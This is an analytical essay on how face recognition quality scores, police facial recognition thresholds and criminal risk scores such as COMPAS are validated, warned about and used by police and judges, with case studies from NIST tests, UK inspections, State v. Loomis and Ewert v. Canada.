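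NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* tests image quality programs on a large scale with border-crossing photographs. It sets the matching threshold so that 15 accurate face matchers miss 1 percent of true matches, then discards the photographs that each quality program ranks lowest. If the ranking were perfect, discarding the lowest 1 percent would eliminate the misses, but the programs do not always give low scores to the photographs that fail to match.

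Daon's *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST*, a vendor's account of its own result, reports a miss rate of 0.30 percent after a 5 percent discard, the best of 56 programs in that scenario in August 2025. Out of 10,000 photographs, 100 would fail to match before any were discarded. Discarding 500 would leave about 29 failures among the other 9,500, so the program would remove about 71 failures along with about 430 photographs that would have matched. Even a perfect program would discard 400 good photographs at that setting, because only 100 were bad.

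### Low scores and good matches

Reports in 2026 questioned whether such filtering is worthwhile with modern matchers. Researchers working with the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested OFIQ with 16 commercial face recognition systems. The systems accurately matched faces that OFIQ had rated as very low quality, and filtering by its score did not substantially reduce errors, according to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases*. The researchers thought OFIQ could still help to choose the best of several pictures. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports that tests by NIST and the UN refugee agency also found that poor scores do not always predict failure.

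Busch replied that the study was less relevant to OFIQ's users because of the size of the DHS data set and the selection of systems. He also describes OFIQ as the best performer in NIST's test, but which program ranks first depends on the date and on how many photographs NIST discards. In September 2025, Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* listed other programs in first place.

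Both sides could be right about their own data, because the value of filtering depends on the matcher. If an older matcher fails on 100 of 10,000 photographs, a good filter can prevent many of those failures. If a newer one fails on only 10, discarding the 500 lowest-quality photographs can prevent at most 10 failures, and at least 490 of the flags will be false alarms. A quality limit is therefore specific to one version of a matcher, and a laboratory that updates the matcher needs to test the limit again.

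### Missed matches and false ones

These tests count missed matches, and a quality score may help little with false ones. *NIST Quality Evaluations* (Grother, 2021) explains that NIST does not test the scores on false matches because most of them occur when two people look alike, even in excellent photographs. Only some result from quality problems such as overexposure.

In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) degraded computer-generated faces step by step and searched for each one in a database of 167. False positives were most common when the images were close to their original quality, although low contrast and high brightness could also produce many. Missed matches became more common as the images got worse, and the highest miss rate was about 20 times the highest false positive rate. A filter that rejected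 the blurriest images would mostly have removed searches that returned no match.

*Peepers & Pixels* (2025), by contrast, reports that heavy blur or very low resolution can increase false positive identifications. The results probably differ because Cuellar and colleagues returned only faces above a fixed similarity threshold, and a badly blurred face resembles nobody closely enough to pass it. If the program instead returns its best candidates regardless of score, and an examiner picks one, blur can push the right person down the list and leave a stranger at the top. How police use these candidates matters as much as the image, so a test of a quality flag has to copy the way police will run the search.

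Cuellar and colleagues had to switch off a safeguard to test the worst images. Their software normally stops if it can't find a face in the picture, and they set it to continue anyway. They had good reason to do this in an experiment, but anyone else who uses the software can change the same setting. An institution can therefore rely on the safeguard only as far as it can trust the record of the settings.

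An image can also look fine and be unsuitable. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) notes that adding sunglasses to a good photograph may leave it looking high in quality while reducing accuracy about as much as noticeable blur. OFIQ counts dark lenses as covering the face, so its component measures could catch a problem that a person glancing at the picture would miss.

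An image's fitness may also depend on the picture it is compared with. Beveridge, Phillips and colleagues observe in *When High-Quality Face Images Match Poorly* that people usually treat quality as a property of a single image. Grother gives the example of head angle, where the match score depends on the difference between the two photographs. Two pictures of someone turned about 30 degrees the same way may match well, though each would get a poor score for pose. A flag based on the probe image alone would be a false alarm in this case.

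### What a flag is worth at different base rates

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 images are unfit, and that a detector catches 90 percent of unfit images and wrongly flags 5 percent of fit ones. It flags 45 unfit images and about 48 fit ones, so slightly more than half of its flags are false alarms. The same detector behaves very differently on a batch in which half the images are unfit, as might happen with night-time footage:

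| | 50 of 1,000 unfit | 500 of 1,000 unfit |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit images flagged | 45 | 450 |
| Fit images flagged | 47.5 | 25 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 49% | 95% |
| Unfit images passed | 5 | 50 |
| Share of passed images that are unfit | 0.6% | 9.5% |

In the first batch, about half the flags are false alarms, so operators may start to ignore them. In the second, the flags are reliable, but an image without one has nearly a 10 percent chance of being unfit. If a prosecutor tells the court that "the software raised no warning," that is strong reassurance in the first setting but much weaker in the second, even though the software is identical. To interpret a flag or its absence, a court needs to know the detector's two error rates and roughly how common unfit images are in that kind of casework.

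Flags are even less reliable in NIST's test, where the base rate is lower. Only 1 percent of the photographs fail to match, and about 14 percent of those that Daon's program discarded were failures. That is tolerable at a border, where a traveller can take another picture in a few seconds, but a false alarm in an investigation could mean losing the only lead.

### Can a tool certify its own fitness?

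A face matcher has no equivalent of a breath tester's control solution, which provides a known answer to check against. Any self-check therefore has to rely on what the matcher's developers learned from other images.

A check that uses the same network as the answer may miss the same errors, much as the ten matchers all agreed on the wrong man. Separate checks look more promising. eu-LISA compared OFIQ with the quality score supplied by the contractor that built the EU's shared matching system. According to Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool*, OFIQ was significantly better at predicting the accuracy of the contractor's own matcher. eu-LISA is not neutral, because it maintains OFIQ, but the European Commission's research centre helped with the evaluation. For a similar reason, *AFID* tested its quality score with three different matchers,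 to make sure that the score predicted more than the performance of its own matcher.

A separate detector is also validated only for a limited range of inputs. If it catches all of 100 dark photographs in a test, its true miss rate for dark photographs is probably below 3 percent, by the same calculation as for any error-free record. The test doesn't measure how well it handles masks or images from a new camera that sharpens faces with AI. A second detector added to check the first would have the same limitation. At some point a person has to decide which defects matter and collect examples of them. The tool can then usefully check inputs against the limits that person set, but this is far short of certifying itself.

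Even a perfect range check would not separate right answers from wrong ones. In the DHS study, the systems accurately matched very low-quality faces of the kind a check would flag. Clear, frontal photographs of two strangers who look alike may pass every check and still produce a false match. A flag gives the defence grounds to demand better tests, but it does not show that the match is false. An unflagged match is still subject to the error rate found in tests on suitable images.

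A flagged result can also become usable later. Suppose a laboratory ran the matcher on 300 night-time frames of different people, none of them in the database, searching as police would, and got no false matches. The true false positive rate for such searches would then probably be below 1 percent. Frames of that kind would be within the validated range, at least for false positives, and the laboratory could adjust the flag.

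## Facial recognition results marked as leads only, and what police did with them

Police can run a face search on almost any picture, without a validated range, and rely on a standing warning that the result is only an investigative lead. Officers must therefore find other evidence before acting on it. British police call such a result "intelligence" rather than evidence. The warning protects people only if officers know about it and follow it, and in November 2026 inspectors reported that some British investigators did not know about it.

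### From a photograph to a list of candidates

A retrospective search starts from a picture that police already have, whereas live facial recognition scans people as they pass a camera. Every force in England and Wales can search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs of people whom police have detained. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes the routine, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the database's software by Britain's measurement institute, explains the settings:

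1. An investigator sends a trained operator a probe image, perhaps a still from a security camera, a phone or a doorbell.
2. The software, made by a company called Cognitec, scores the probe image for similarity against the custody photographs.
3. It lists the photographs with the highest scores as candidates. One setting fixes the maximum length of the list. Another, the threshold, is the lowest score a photograph needs to appear on it.
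4. The operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye and passes any match to the investigating officer.
5. The officer checks the match again and looks for other evidence.

First place on the list means only that no other photograph scored higher. If a database holds photographs of five strangers but not the offender, and they score 0.31, 0.44, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.66, the stranger with 0.66 comes first. Adding more strangers can raise the top score but never lower it, so the best wrong candidate from a large database may look convincing.

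A threshold lets the software return nobody, which is a form of abstention. To measure its effect, the laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but every search for an absent person would also have produced candidates. Higher thresholds gave these results:

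| Threshold | Person in database: software returns the right person | Person not in database: software returns a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

If police ran 1,000 searches and 300 of the people sought were in the database, the software would find 299 of them at a threshold of 0.70 and return strangers in 228 of the other 700 searches. About 43 percent of the searches that returned candidates would therefore return only wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.80, the share would be 6 percent. An officer can't judge how likely a candidate is to be the right person without knowing the threshold and roughly how often the people police look for are in the database.

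### What the warning asks of an officer

According to the *Summary*, results from the database "are not evidential and are treated as intelligence". Users must compare the faces themselves and always look for corroboration before taking any decision. This standing warning is the same for good and bad candidate matches, so its value depends entirely on the enquiries that follow.

The operator and the officer both compare the same two faces, and the software selected one of them because it resembles the other. Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like the offender to fool a careful officer. If police had found a suspect through a fingerprint or a tip, that close a resemblance would be strong additional evidence. But a database of 10 million people would contain about 100 such lookalikes, and a search is an efficient way to find them, so an officer learns rather little from thinking that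 the top candidate looks just like the person in the footage.

For the same reason, a witness picking the candidate out of a line-up is weaker corroboration than it seems. Better corroboration comes from evidence unrelated to the face, such as phone records that place the candidate near the scene or stolen goods found in the candidate's home. Such evidence can also clear the candidate, for example by showing that they were in another city at the time.

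### The November 2026 inspection

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published a report on retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches on 11 November 2026. It covered police forces and the National Crime Agency. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), an account of the findings by the news site Bot Mutiny. Some investigators also acted on possible matches without making enough other enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action.

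The warning may have been lost between the operator and the investigator. The *Summary* notes that in 2025 police had reissued their guidance to remind "trained users" of the human checks. Those users are the operators who run the searches, but the inspectors found that investigators, who act on the results, were unaware of the rule. Reminding operators does not help an investigator who receives a name and a photograph without the caution.

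Printing the rule on every result would help investigators who have never heard of it, but would do less for those who know it and still make too few enquiries. For them, a force could require a supervisor to see the other evidence before approving an arrest.

The inspection also found that some users submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. In the National Physical Laboratory's own test, a small extra face in the background had sometimes caused a false recognition. Its staff noticed that the results looked odd and checked them. An operator working on a real case does not know the correct match, so a candidate who matches a bystander may look like any other lead. Image quality software could flag some of these pictures before the search.

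The database's software rejects some unsuitable images by returning an error when it cannot find the eyes. But an operator can mark the eyes by hand and run the search again. The laboratory marked the eyes by hand in 28 images, including some that the software had at first been unable to process. This is useful when the software has missed a clear pair of eyes. On a blurred frame, however, the operator may be guessing where the eyes are, and the list of candidates will not show that the software first returned an error.

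Inspectors also found gaps in the records of searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software and so has an interest in the subject. Poor records make the other failures hard to discover. If nobody logs the search, a defence lawyer may never learn that the investigation began with a list of lookalikes, and so have no reason to ask about the probe image, the threshold or the other candidates. A judge asked to approve a warrant may not learn this either if the application says only that police "identified" the suspect.

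Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, CaraComp reports from the inspection. Of these, 74 percent, or about 216,000, returned at least one possible match for somebody to check. POST, the research office of the UK Parliament, counted 252,798 searches in 2024. The inspectorate had earlier encouraged forces to make fuller use of the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

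Bot Mutiny relays the findings in phrases such as "some investigators" and "a small number of cases", with no percentages. The findings show that the lead-only rule fails to reach part of its audience, but they are too vague for estimating how large that part is.

Audits by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, support the view that forces manage these searches unevenly. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reports that the ICO audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, and describes the results as mixed. In *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, Muncaster (2026) reports that compliance was weaker for retrospective searches than for live ones. This may be because live deployments happen in public and attract protests and press coverage, while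 an operator can run a retrospective search at a desk without anyone outside the force noticing.

### Arrests in Jacksonville

American police generally need probable cause to arrest someone, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime. Under the lead-only rule, a candidate list is not probable cause, because it is supposed to start the search for such facts.

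McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes the arrests in Jacksonville, Florida, to officers who treated candidate results as probable cause instead of investigating independently. The warning therefore failed when investigators were deciding whether they had enough evidence for an arrest, long before the rules on expert testimony would apply.

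The British inspectors described much the same mistake under a different legal system and with a different database, so it is hard to blame on a single badly trained department. A name and a photograph that closely resembles the offender are persuasive, and they can outweigh a general caution.

### Error rates by group

The lead-only rule would be easier to follow sensibly if officers knew when a candidate was especially likely to be wrong. The National Physical Laboratory produced some of that information for the Police National Database. It found that the risk of a false candidate varied greatly with the ethnicity, sex and age of the person in the probe image. These are the shares of searches for absent people that returned at least one stranger:

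| Person in probe image | Threshold 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

Age mattered too. At 0.80 the rate was 5.2 percent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 percent for those over 41.

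The rates at which searches return a stranger are a better guide to the danger than the ratio between Black and white women, which press coverage has concentrated on. At a threshold of 0.80, the rates are 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.1 percent for white women, a ratio of about 100 to 1. But white women made up only about a fifth of the volunteers, so their 0.1 percent probably represents a single false match in some 800 searches, and one more would have halved the ratio. At 0.70 the ratio is below 5 to 1, yet Black women are much worse off, because 71.6 percent of their searches return a stranger.

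A false match puts a stranger whose photograph is in the database at risk, not the person in the probe image. Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person police are looking for. The laboratory therefore estimated which groups the false top candidates would come from in searches for people who are not in the database, if the probe images had the same demographic mix as arrests in England and Wales. White men make up about 69 percent of those arrests and Asian men about 7 percent. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would make up 29 percent of the false top candidates and Asian men 27 percent.

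Removing the threshold would reduce this imbalance but harm everyone. In 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database, about 38 white men and 35 Asian men would wrongly rank first with a threshold of 0.70, compared with about 470 and 190 with no threshold. These estimates illustrate the effect but do not predict it, because the test database contained equal numbers from each of the six groups and the real one presumably does not.

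A strict threshold misses people of some races more often than others. At 0.90 the software returned no false matches, but it missed about 13 percent of the Black people who were in the database, 9 percent of the white people and 2 percent of the Asian people.

### How far the test reaches

All these figures come from good photographs. The faces had to be in focus and fully visible, with the eyes open and about 200 pixels apart, and the photographer retook any blurred picture. Lighting varied, and some people wore hats or sunglasses, but none of the pictures resembled a poor frame from a security camera. The National Physical Laboratory acknowledged that scores change with image quality and that police might have to adjust the threshold for different uses. The test did not cover blurred images like those the inspectors found, and the rates of missed and false matches on them could be quite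 different.

Database size is another gap. The Police National Database has about 106 times as many photographs as the test database and so more potential lookalikes. At a threshold of 0.85, 0.2 percent of searches for absent people returned a stranger. If each additional 180,000 photographs brought the same independent chance of a false match, the rate for the full database would be:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^106 ≈ 0.19

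That is 19 percent of searches. The true figure is probably lower, because false matches tend to concentrate on certain faces and the real database has a different mix of people. Still, a near-zero rate in the test does not guarantee a near-zero rate in use.

The test also left out the human checks. The laboratory ran the searches in batches and counted what the software returned, so its figures are error rates for candidate lists, not for police identifications. Operators may reject most of the false candidates, but the test did not measure whether they do, or whether they do so equally well in every group.

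### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, reported in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, show that the council then ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

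The fall from 56 to 14 percent can be read in two very different ways. The first assumes that real probe images behaved like the laboratory's photographs. In that case, a strict threshold would find about 92 percent of the people who were in the database and almost no strangers, so a 14 percent success rate would mean that only about 15 percent of the people sought were in the database. At the lower threshold, about 41 of every 56 searches that returned a candidate would then have returned only strangers, and the forces would mostly have been complaining about losing false leads.

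But real probe images are often poor, and poor images lower the scores of true matches too. If half the people sought were in the database and the strict threshold found only 28 percent of them, that would also produce matches in 14 percent of searches. In that case, most of the leads the forces lost could have been good ones.

The truth could be anywhere between these two. The council had a good measure of how many leads it was losing, but the published evidence includes no measure of how many of those leads were useful. To find out, forces would have had to record how many of the candidates that appeared only at the lower threshold turned out to be the right person.

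The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The *Summary* puts the success rate at the operational setting at over 99 percent when the right person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, rates that high appear only at a threshold of about 0.80 or below, which suggests that police use a threshold in that range. Differences between groups are large at those thresholds. The Home Office describes these differences as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". The published table is of little use in a case unless the officer knows the threshold, which is needed to look up the false match rate for someone like the candidate.

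### Reviewers who learned late

Most of the people responsible for oversight learned of the software's weaknesses years after tests had found them. Home Office tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups, according to Wilding and Boffey. The police chiefs knew of the laboratory's findings from September 2024, and the Home Office published them in December 2025.

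The ICO learned of the problem only in the week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December. Emily Keaney, the deputy commissioner, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO sooner, although it dealt regularly with the Home Office and police. The ICO had been in contact with people who knew of the problem for about 14 months. During that time the police council raised the threshold and lowered it again, and the ICO could not question the decision because it did not know about it.

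The association of the commissioners who oversee police forces locally (APCC, 2025) also objected that police had known of the failures for some time without telling the affected communities or the main bodies in the field. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked the Home Office to consider how regulators could receive such research promptly.

The law of evidence is a poor remedy for this kind of delay. A defence lawyer can ask for the test results in one case, but only after a charge, and only if the lawyer knows that police ran a search. A regulator could act on the whole system at once if developers and police had to report test results to it. In November 2026 the government announced plans for a new independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

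In response to the findings, the Home Office bought a new algorithm, which it expected to test in operation in early 2026, and asked HMICFRS for the inspection. The *Summary* says the new algorithm can run at settings with "no significant demographic variation", where "significant" means statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.85, the old algorithm returned strangers for 1.2 percent of Black women and no white women, but the laboratory judged the differences at that setting too small to be statistically significant with 401 volunteers. A larger test might have confirmed them. In November 2026 the inspectors still reported that the algorithm was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly.

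### The police case

Police have strong reasons to want the searches. The Home Office's *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023) says that identifying a suspect can take minutes, down from about 14 days. The tool can also help identify missing people and the dead. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* notes that officers have compared photographs by hand for more than a century, and that the software speeds this up by producing a shortlist for people to investigate. Without it, officers would still look through photographs, and nobody has measured their errors for each group and threshold.

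The lead-only rule also gives police a reasonable argument for a low match threshold. If officers always investigate further, a false candidate wastes some police time and perhaps leads to an awkward visit, while a missed match may leave a violent offender free, so a list with several strangers and one offender is worth having. This argument becomes weaker the more often investigators mistake a lead for proof.

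The Home Office maintains that people are involved at every step and that the checks existed before the laboratory's test. Wilding and Boffey found in the council's documents that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database. That record would be impressive for around 25,000 searches a month if it were complete. The APCC accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but thought this was "more by luck than design".

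A force can report a wrongful arrest only if it has recognised the arrest as wrongful and traced it to a search. Missing search records make the tracing harder. A count of wrongful arrests also leaves out people whom police questioned or suspected but did not arrest, and nobody knows how many there are. For example, police did not arrest Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist in London, but he said they held him for 30 minutes after live facial recognition cameras produced a wrong match.

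### What known failures cannot show

The public learns about wrongful arrests through lawsuits and journalists, and the worst cases are the most likely to become known. CaraComp has covered a grandmother who spent six months in jail after a wrong match, but a person who spends an afternoon in a police station because of one will rarely make the news.

The warning failed in every known wrongful arrest, since there would have been no arrest if it had worked. These cases can therefore help explain how warnings fail, but not how often. Ten known wrongful arrests could come from 20 false candidates who reached investigators, a failure rate of 50%, or from 10,000, a failure rate of 0.1%. Unreported wrongful arrests would raise both rates.

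Data are missing on how many false candidates officers investigated and then dropped. According to Computer Weekly's report on the commissioner's review, Scotland also lacked data on the outcomes of searches. Police forces could collect these data without new technology. An auditor would take a random sample of searches and record the probe image's quality, the threshold, which candidates went to an investigator, what other evidence the investigator sought and whether the candidate was the right person.

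With 1,000 false candidates in such a sample, an auditor could count how many led to an arrest and how many the operator or investigator rejected first. The auditor could also ask each investigator what they thought the result meant. If those who knew the lead-only rule made as many unjustified arrests as those who didn't, better labels would not be enough, and forces would need a rule against arresting anyone until someone has checked the other evidence.

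## Risk scores given to judges with written warnings

Some British investigators never learned that a face match was only a lead. Wisconsin's highest court tried to prevent a similar gap in knowledge at sentencing by requiring written cautions with a widely used risk score whenever a judge sees it. The cautions should therefore reach the person who decides the sentence, but it is less clear how a judge can use them.

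### How a risk score is built

A recidivism score estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime, based on what other people with a similar history did. A hypothetical tool gives one point each for being under 25, having a first arrest before 16, being unemployed, and having broken the terms of earlier supervision. The developer follows 1,000 released prisoners for two years, counting new arrests as a stand-in for new crimes. Police arrest 120 of the 200 people with four points, or 60 percent. A new defendant with four points belongs to a group with a 60 percent arrest rate, but the score doesn't show whether this particular defendant will be arrested.

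A second state adopts the tool. Policing and job prospects differ there, and police arrest only 40 percent of the people with four points. The tool may still rank people correctly, because those with four points are arrested more often than those with none. But a judge who takes four points to mean a 60 percent chance of arrest will overestimate the risk by half. A good result in one population is some reason to expect a similar ranking in another, but a much weaker reason to trust the percentages. Even the ranking can fail in a town where hardly anyone has a job, because unemployment there does little to predict who will reoffend.

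The best-known tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by a company then called Northpointe. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court described its output as three bars, each scored from one to ten, which show the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime and of a violent crime. The scores are based on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Northpointe tells users in its guide that the tool predicts the behaviour of groups, not individuals.

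Tests of COMPAS gave conflicting results. New York's criminal justice agency found its accuracy satisfactory. In 2007, reviewers for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. A 2010 California validation study concluded that it was reliable. The study measured how often a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The general scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70, but the violence scale fell short. Wisconsin adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012 but had not completed its own validation study by 2016.

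### *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the corrections department prepared a background report with a COMPAS risk assessment attached. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales.

The report already warned the judge that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether the offender should go to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless cited the scores as factors in "determining the appropriate sentence". The judge ruled out probation because of the crime, Loomis's record on supervision and the risk tools, which together suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

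Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret, so a defendant could not check its accuracy. The score also took gender into account, and it was based on group data even though Wisconsin law requires individualized sentences.

The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, including a count of 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that the score was wrong. But checking the answers could show only whether the tool received the right input. Neither Loomis nor the court could check whether the formula worked on people in Wisconsin. Loomis also could not demand proof under *Daubert*, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin.

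The two sides disagreed about how the software used gender. The state said the software compared each person with others of the same gender, and the court accepted that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate. If the state was right, a score of 8 could represent quite different rates of reoffending for a woman and a man, since men reoffend more often on average. The court did not require anyone to tell judges about this possible difference.

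The court held that judges may use the score, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge had later said it would have been the same without COMPAS. An appeal court has no good way to test such a statement, although Loomis's lawyer conceded that the other reasons would have been enough.

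### The five cautions

The court then ordered that any report with a COMPAS score list these limits on its use and give five cautions:

| Caution | Whom it concerns | What the judge still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The maker has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores | Everyone | Whether the weights suit this defendant |
| Scores use group data and identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk person | Everyone | How often people in the group reoffend |
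| Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk | Minority defendants | How large any error is |
| The comparison is with a national sample, nobody has completed a Wisconsin validation study, and tools need constant monitoring and updating | Everyone | Whether Wisconsin's rates are higher or lower |
| The tool's purpose was to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing | Everyone | Whether it works worse at sentencing |

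All five warnings are worded the same in every report, although the one about minority offenders matters more for some defendants than others. The fourth comes closest to stating which defendants the tool has been validated for, and it excludes every defendant in Wisconsin.

The court said that if a study of Wisconsin defendants were done, the caution should be removed or replaced with an explanation of the results. It also wanted the whole list of cautions updated as evidence accumulated.

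The software could tailor some warnings to the person without new research. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The software has the offender's record, so it could print a note whenever someone with no violent offence receives a high violence score. The note would prevent a likely misreading of the score, though it would not be a true out-of-range flag, because the developer may have tested the tool on many such people.

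Two justices wrote separately about how judges would use the score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe when it "needed all the help it could get."

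### *Ewert v. Canada*

Two years later, a Canadian prisoner won a ruling that made the institution using an unvalidated tool responsible for dealing with the problem. Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The Correctional Service of Canada used five psychological and statistical tools to assess prisoners for psychopathy or the risk of new violent or sexual crimes. The tools' developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), scores from some of the tools affected Ewert's security classification, requests for escorted leave and prospects of a parole recommendation.

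Ewert first complained in April 2000. The prison service acknowledged that questions remained about using the tools on Indigenous prisoners and said it would get an outside opinion, but never did. In 2005 it closed the complaint, saying it was reviewing its tools. Federal courts dismissed a legal challenge in 2007 and 2008, partly because that review was under way. When the case went to trial, the judge found no evidence that the service had ever completed the research.

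Canadian law requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. Government lawyers argued that this covered only record-keeping, so a correctly recorded score would satisfy it. They also argued that a statistical score can predict well or badly but cannot be "accurate". Richard Wagner, writing for seven of the nine judges, rejected both arguments. The government valued the tools because scientists could validate them, and Wagner thought this strengthened the case for requiring the service to check them.

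Nobody knew how wrong the scores were. Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools probably worked somewhat differently on Indigenous people, but that the bias could be small and tolerable or profound and intolerable. Wagner noted that an error could also run towards leniency and leave the public less safe. The lack of evidence had opposite effects on Ewert's two main claims:

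- Under the statute, Ewert did not have to prove that any score was wrong. It was enough that the service had known of credible doubts since 2000, could have done the research, and had done none on these tools.
- Under the constitution's guarantee of liberty and security, Ewert had to show that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to predicting risk. A tool of unknown accuracy might still predict something, so this claim failed.

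The service had already shown that such research was possible by testing other statistical tools on Indigenous prisoners, and it had stopped using those tools for that group. The court said that to keep using the five tools, the service must at least study whether and how much their performance differed for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to change how it used the tools or stop using them for this group.

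After a dispute that had lasted 18 years, the court declared only that the service had breached its duty. It set no deadline for the research and did not overturn any decision based on the scores. Ewert would have had to start new proceedings to get an order stopping the service from using the tools. Two judges would have refused even the declaration, because they read the duty as one to keep accurate records and thought Ewert should challenge individual decisions instead.

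### What judges do with scores

The Wisconsin court's approach assumes that judges will give a score less weight when they have reason to. Judges do not follow these tools automatically. *Judging Risk* cites a court finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial services department's release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time. It is harder to establish whether judges depart from the advice when it is wrong.

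Virginia adopted risk assessment for sentencing statewide in 2002, and in 2011 Kentucky made it mandatory for pretrial custody decisions. Both states wanted to incarcerate fewer people. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that many judges ignored the recommendations.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to risk assessment but systematically departed from the recommendations. The change did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. The 2019 version of the study reported that people with high scores got longer sentences, people with low scores got shorter ones, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

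The pattern of overrides suggested that judges had legitimate aims besides preventing crime, since a sentence is also supposed to reflect blame. Youth, for example, tends to raise a risk score, but a judge may consider a 19-year-old less blameworthy than a 40-year-old. The overrides are therefore poor evidence that judges were correcting the tool's mistakes. A judge might override an accurate score for a good reason, or follow an inaccurate one because nothing else in the file contradicted it.

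Discretion can also create new disparities. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* explains that Kentucky already used risk scores when it added bail recommendations, so researchers could separate the effects of the two. Albright, an economist at the bank, found that some decision-makers followed the recommendations more than others. As a result, lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Even when every judge treats both groups alike, white defendants will benefit more if judges who see mostly white defendants follow lenient advice more often than those who see mostly Black defendants.

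A randomised trial avoids some of the problems of comparing judges before and after a reform. Researchers ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, using the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, quote the trial's researchers as finding "little impact" on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. The judge may have disregarded the scores, or the scores may mostly have matched what the judge already thought.

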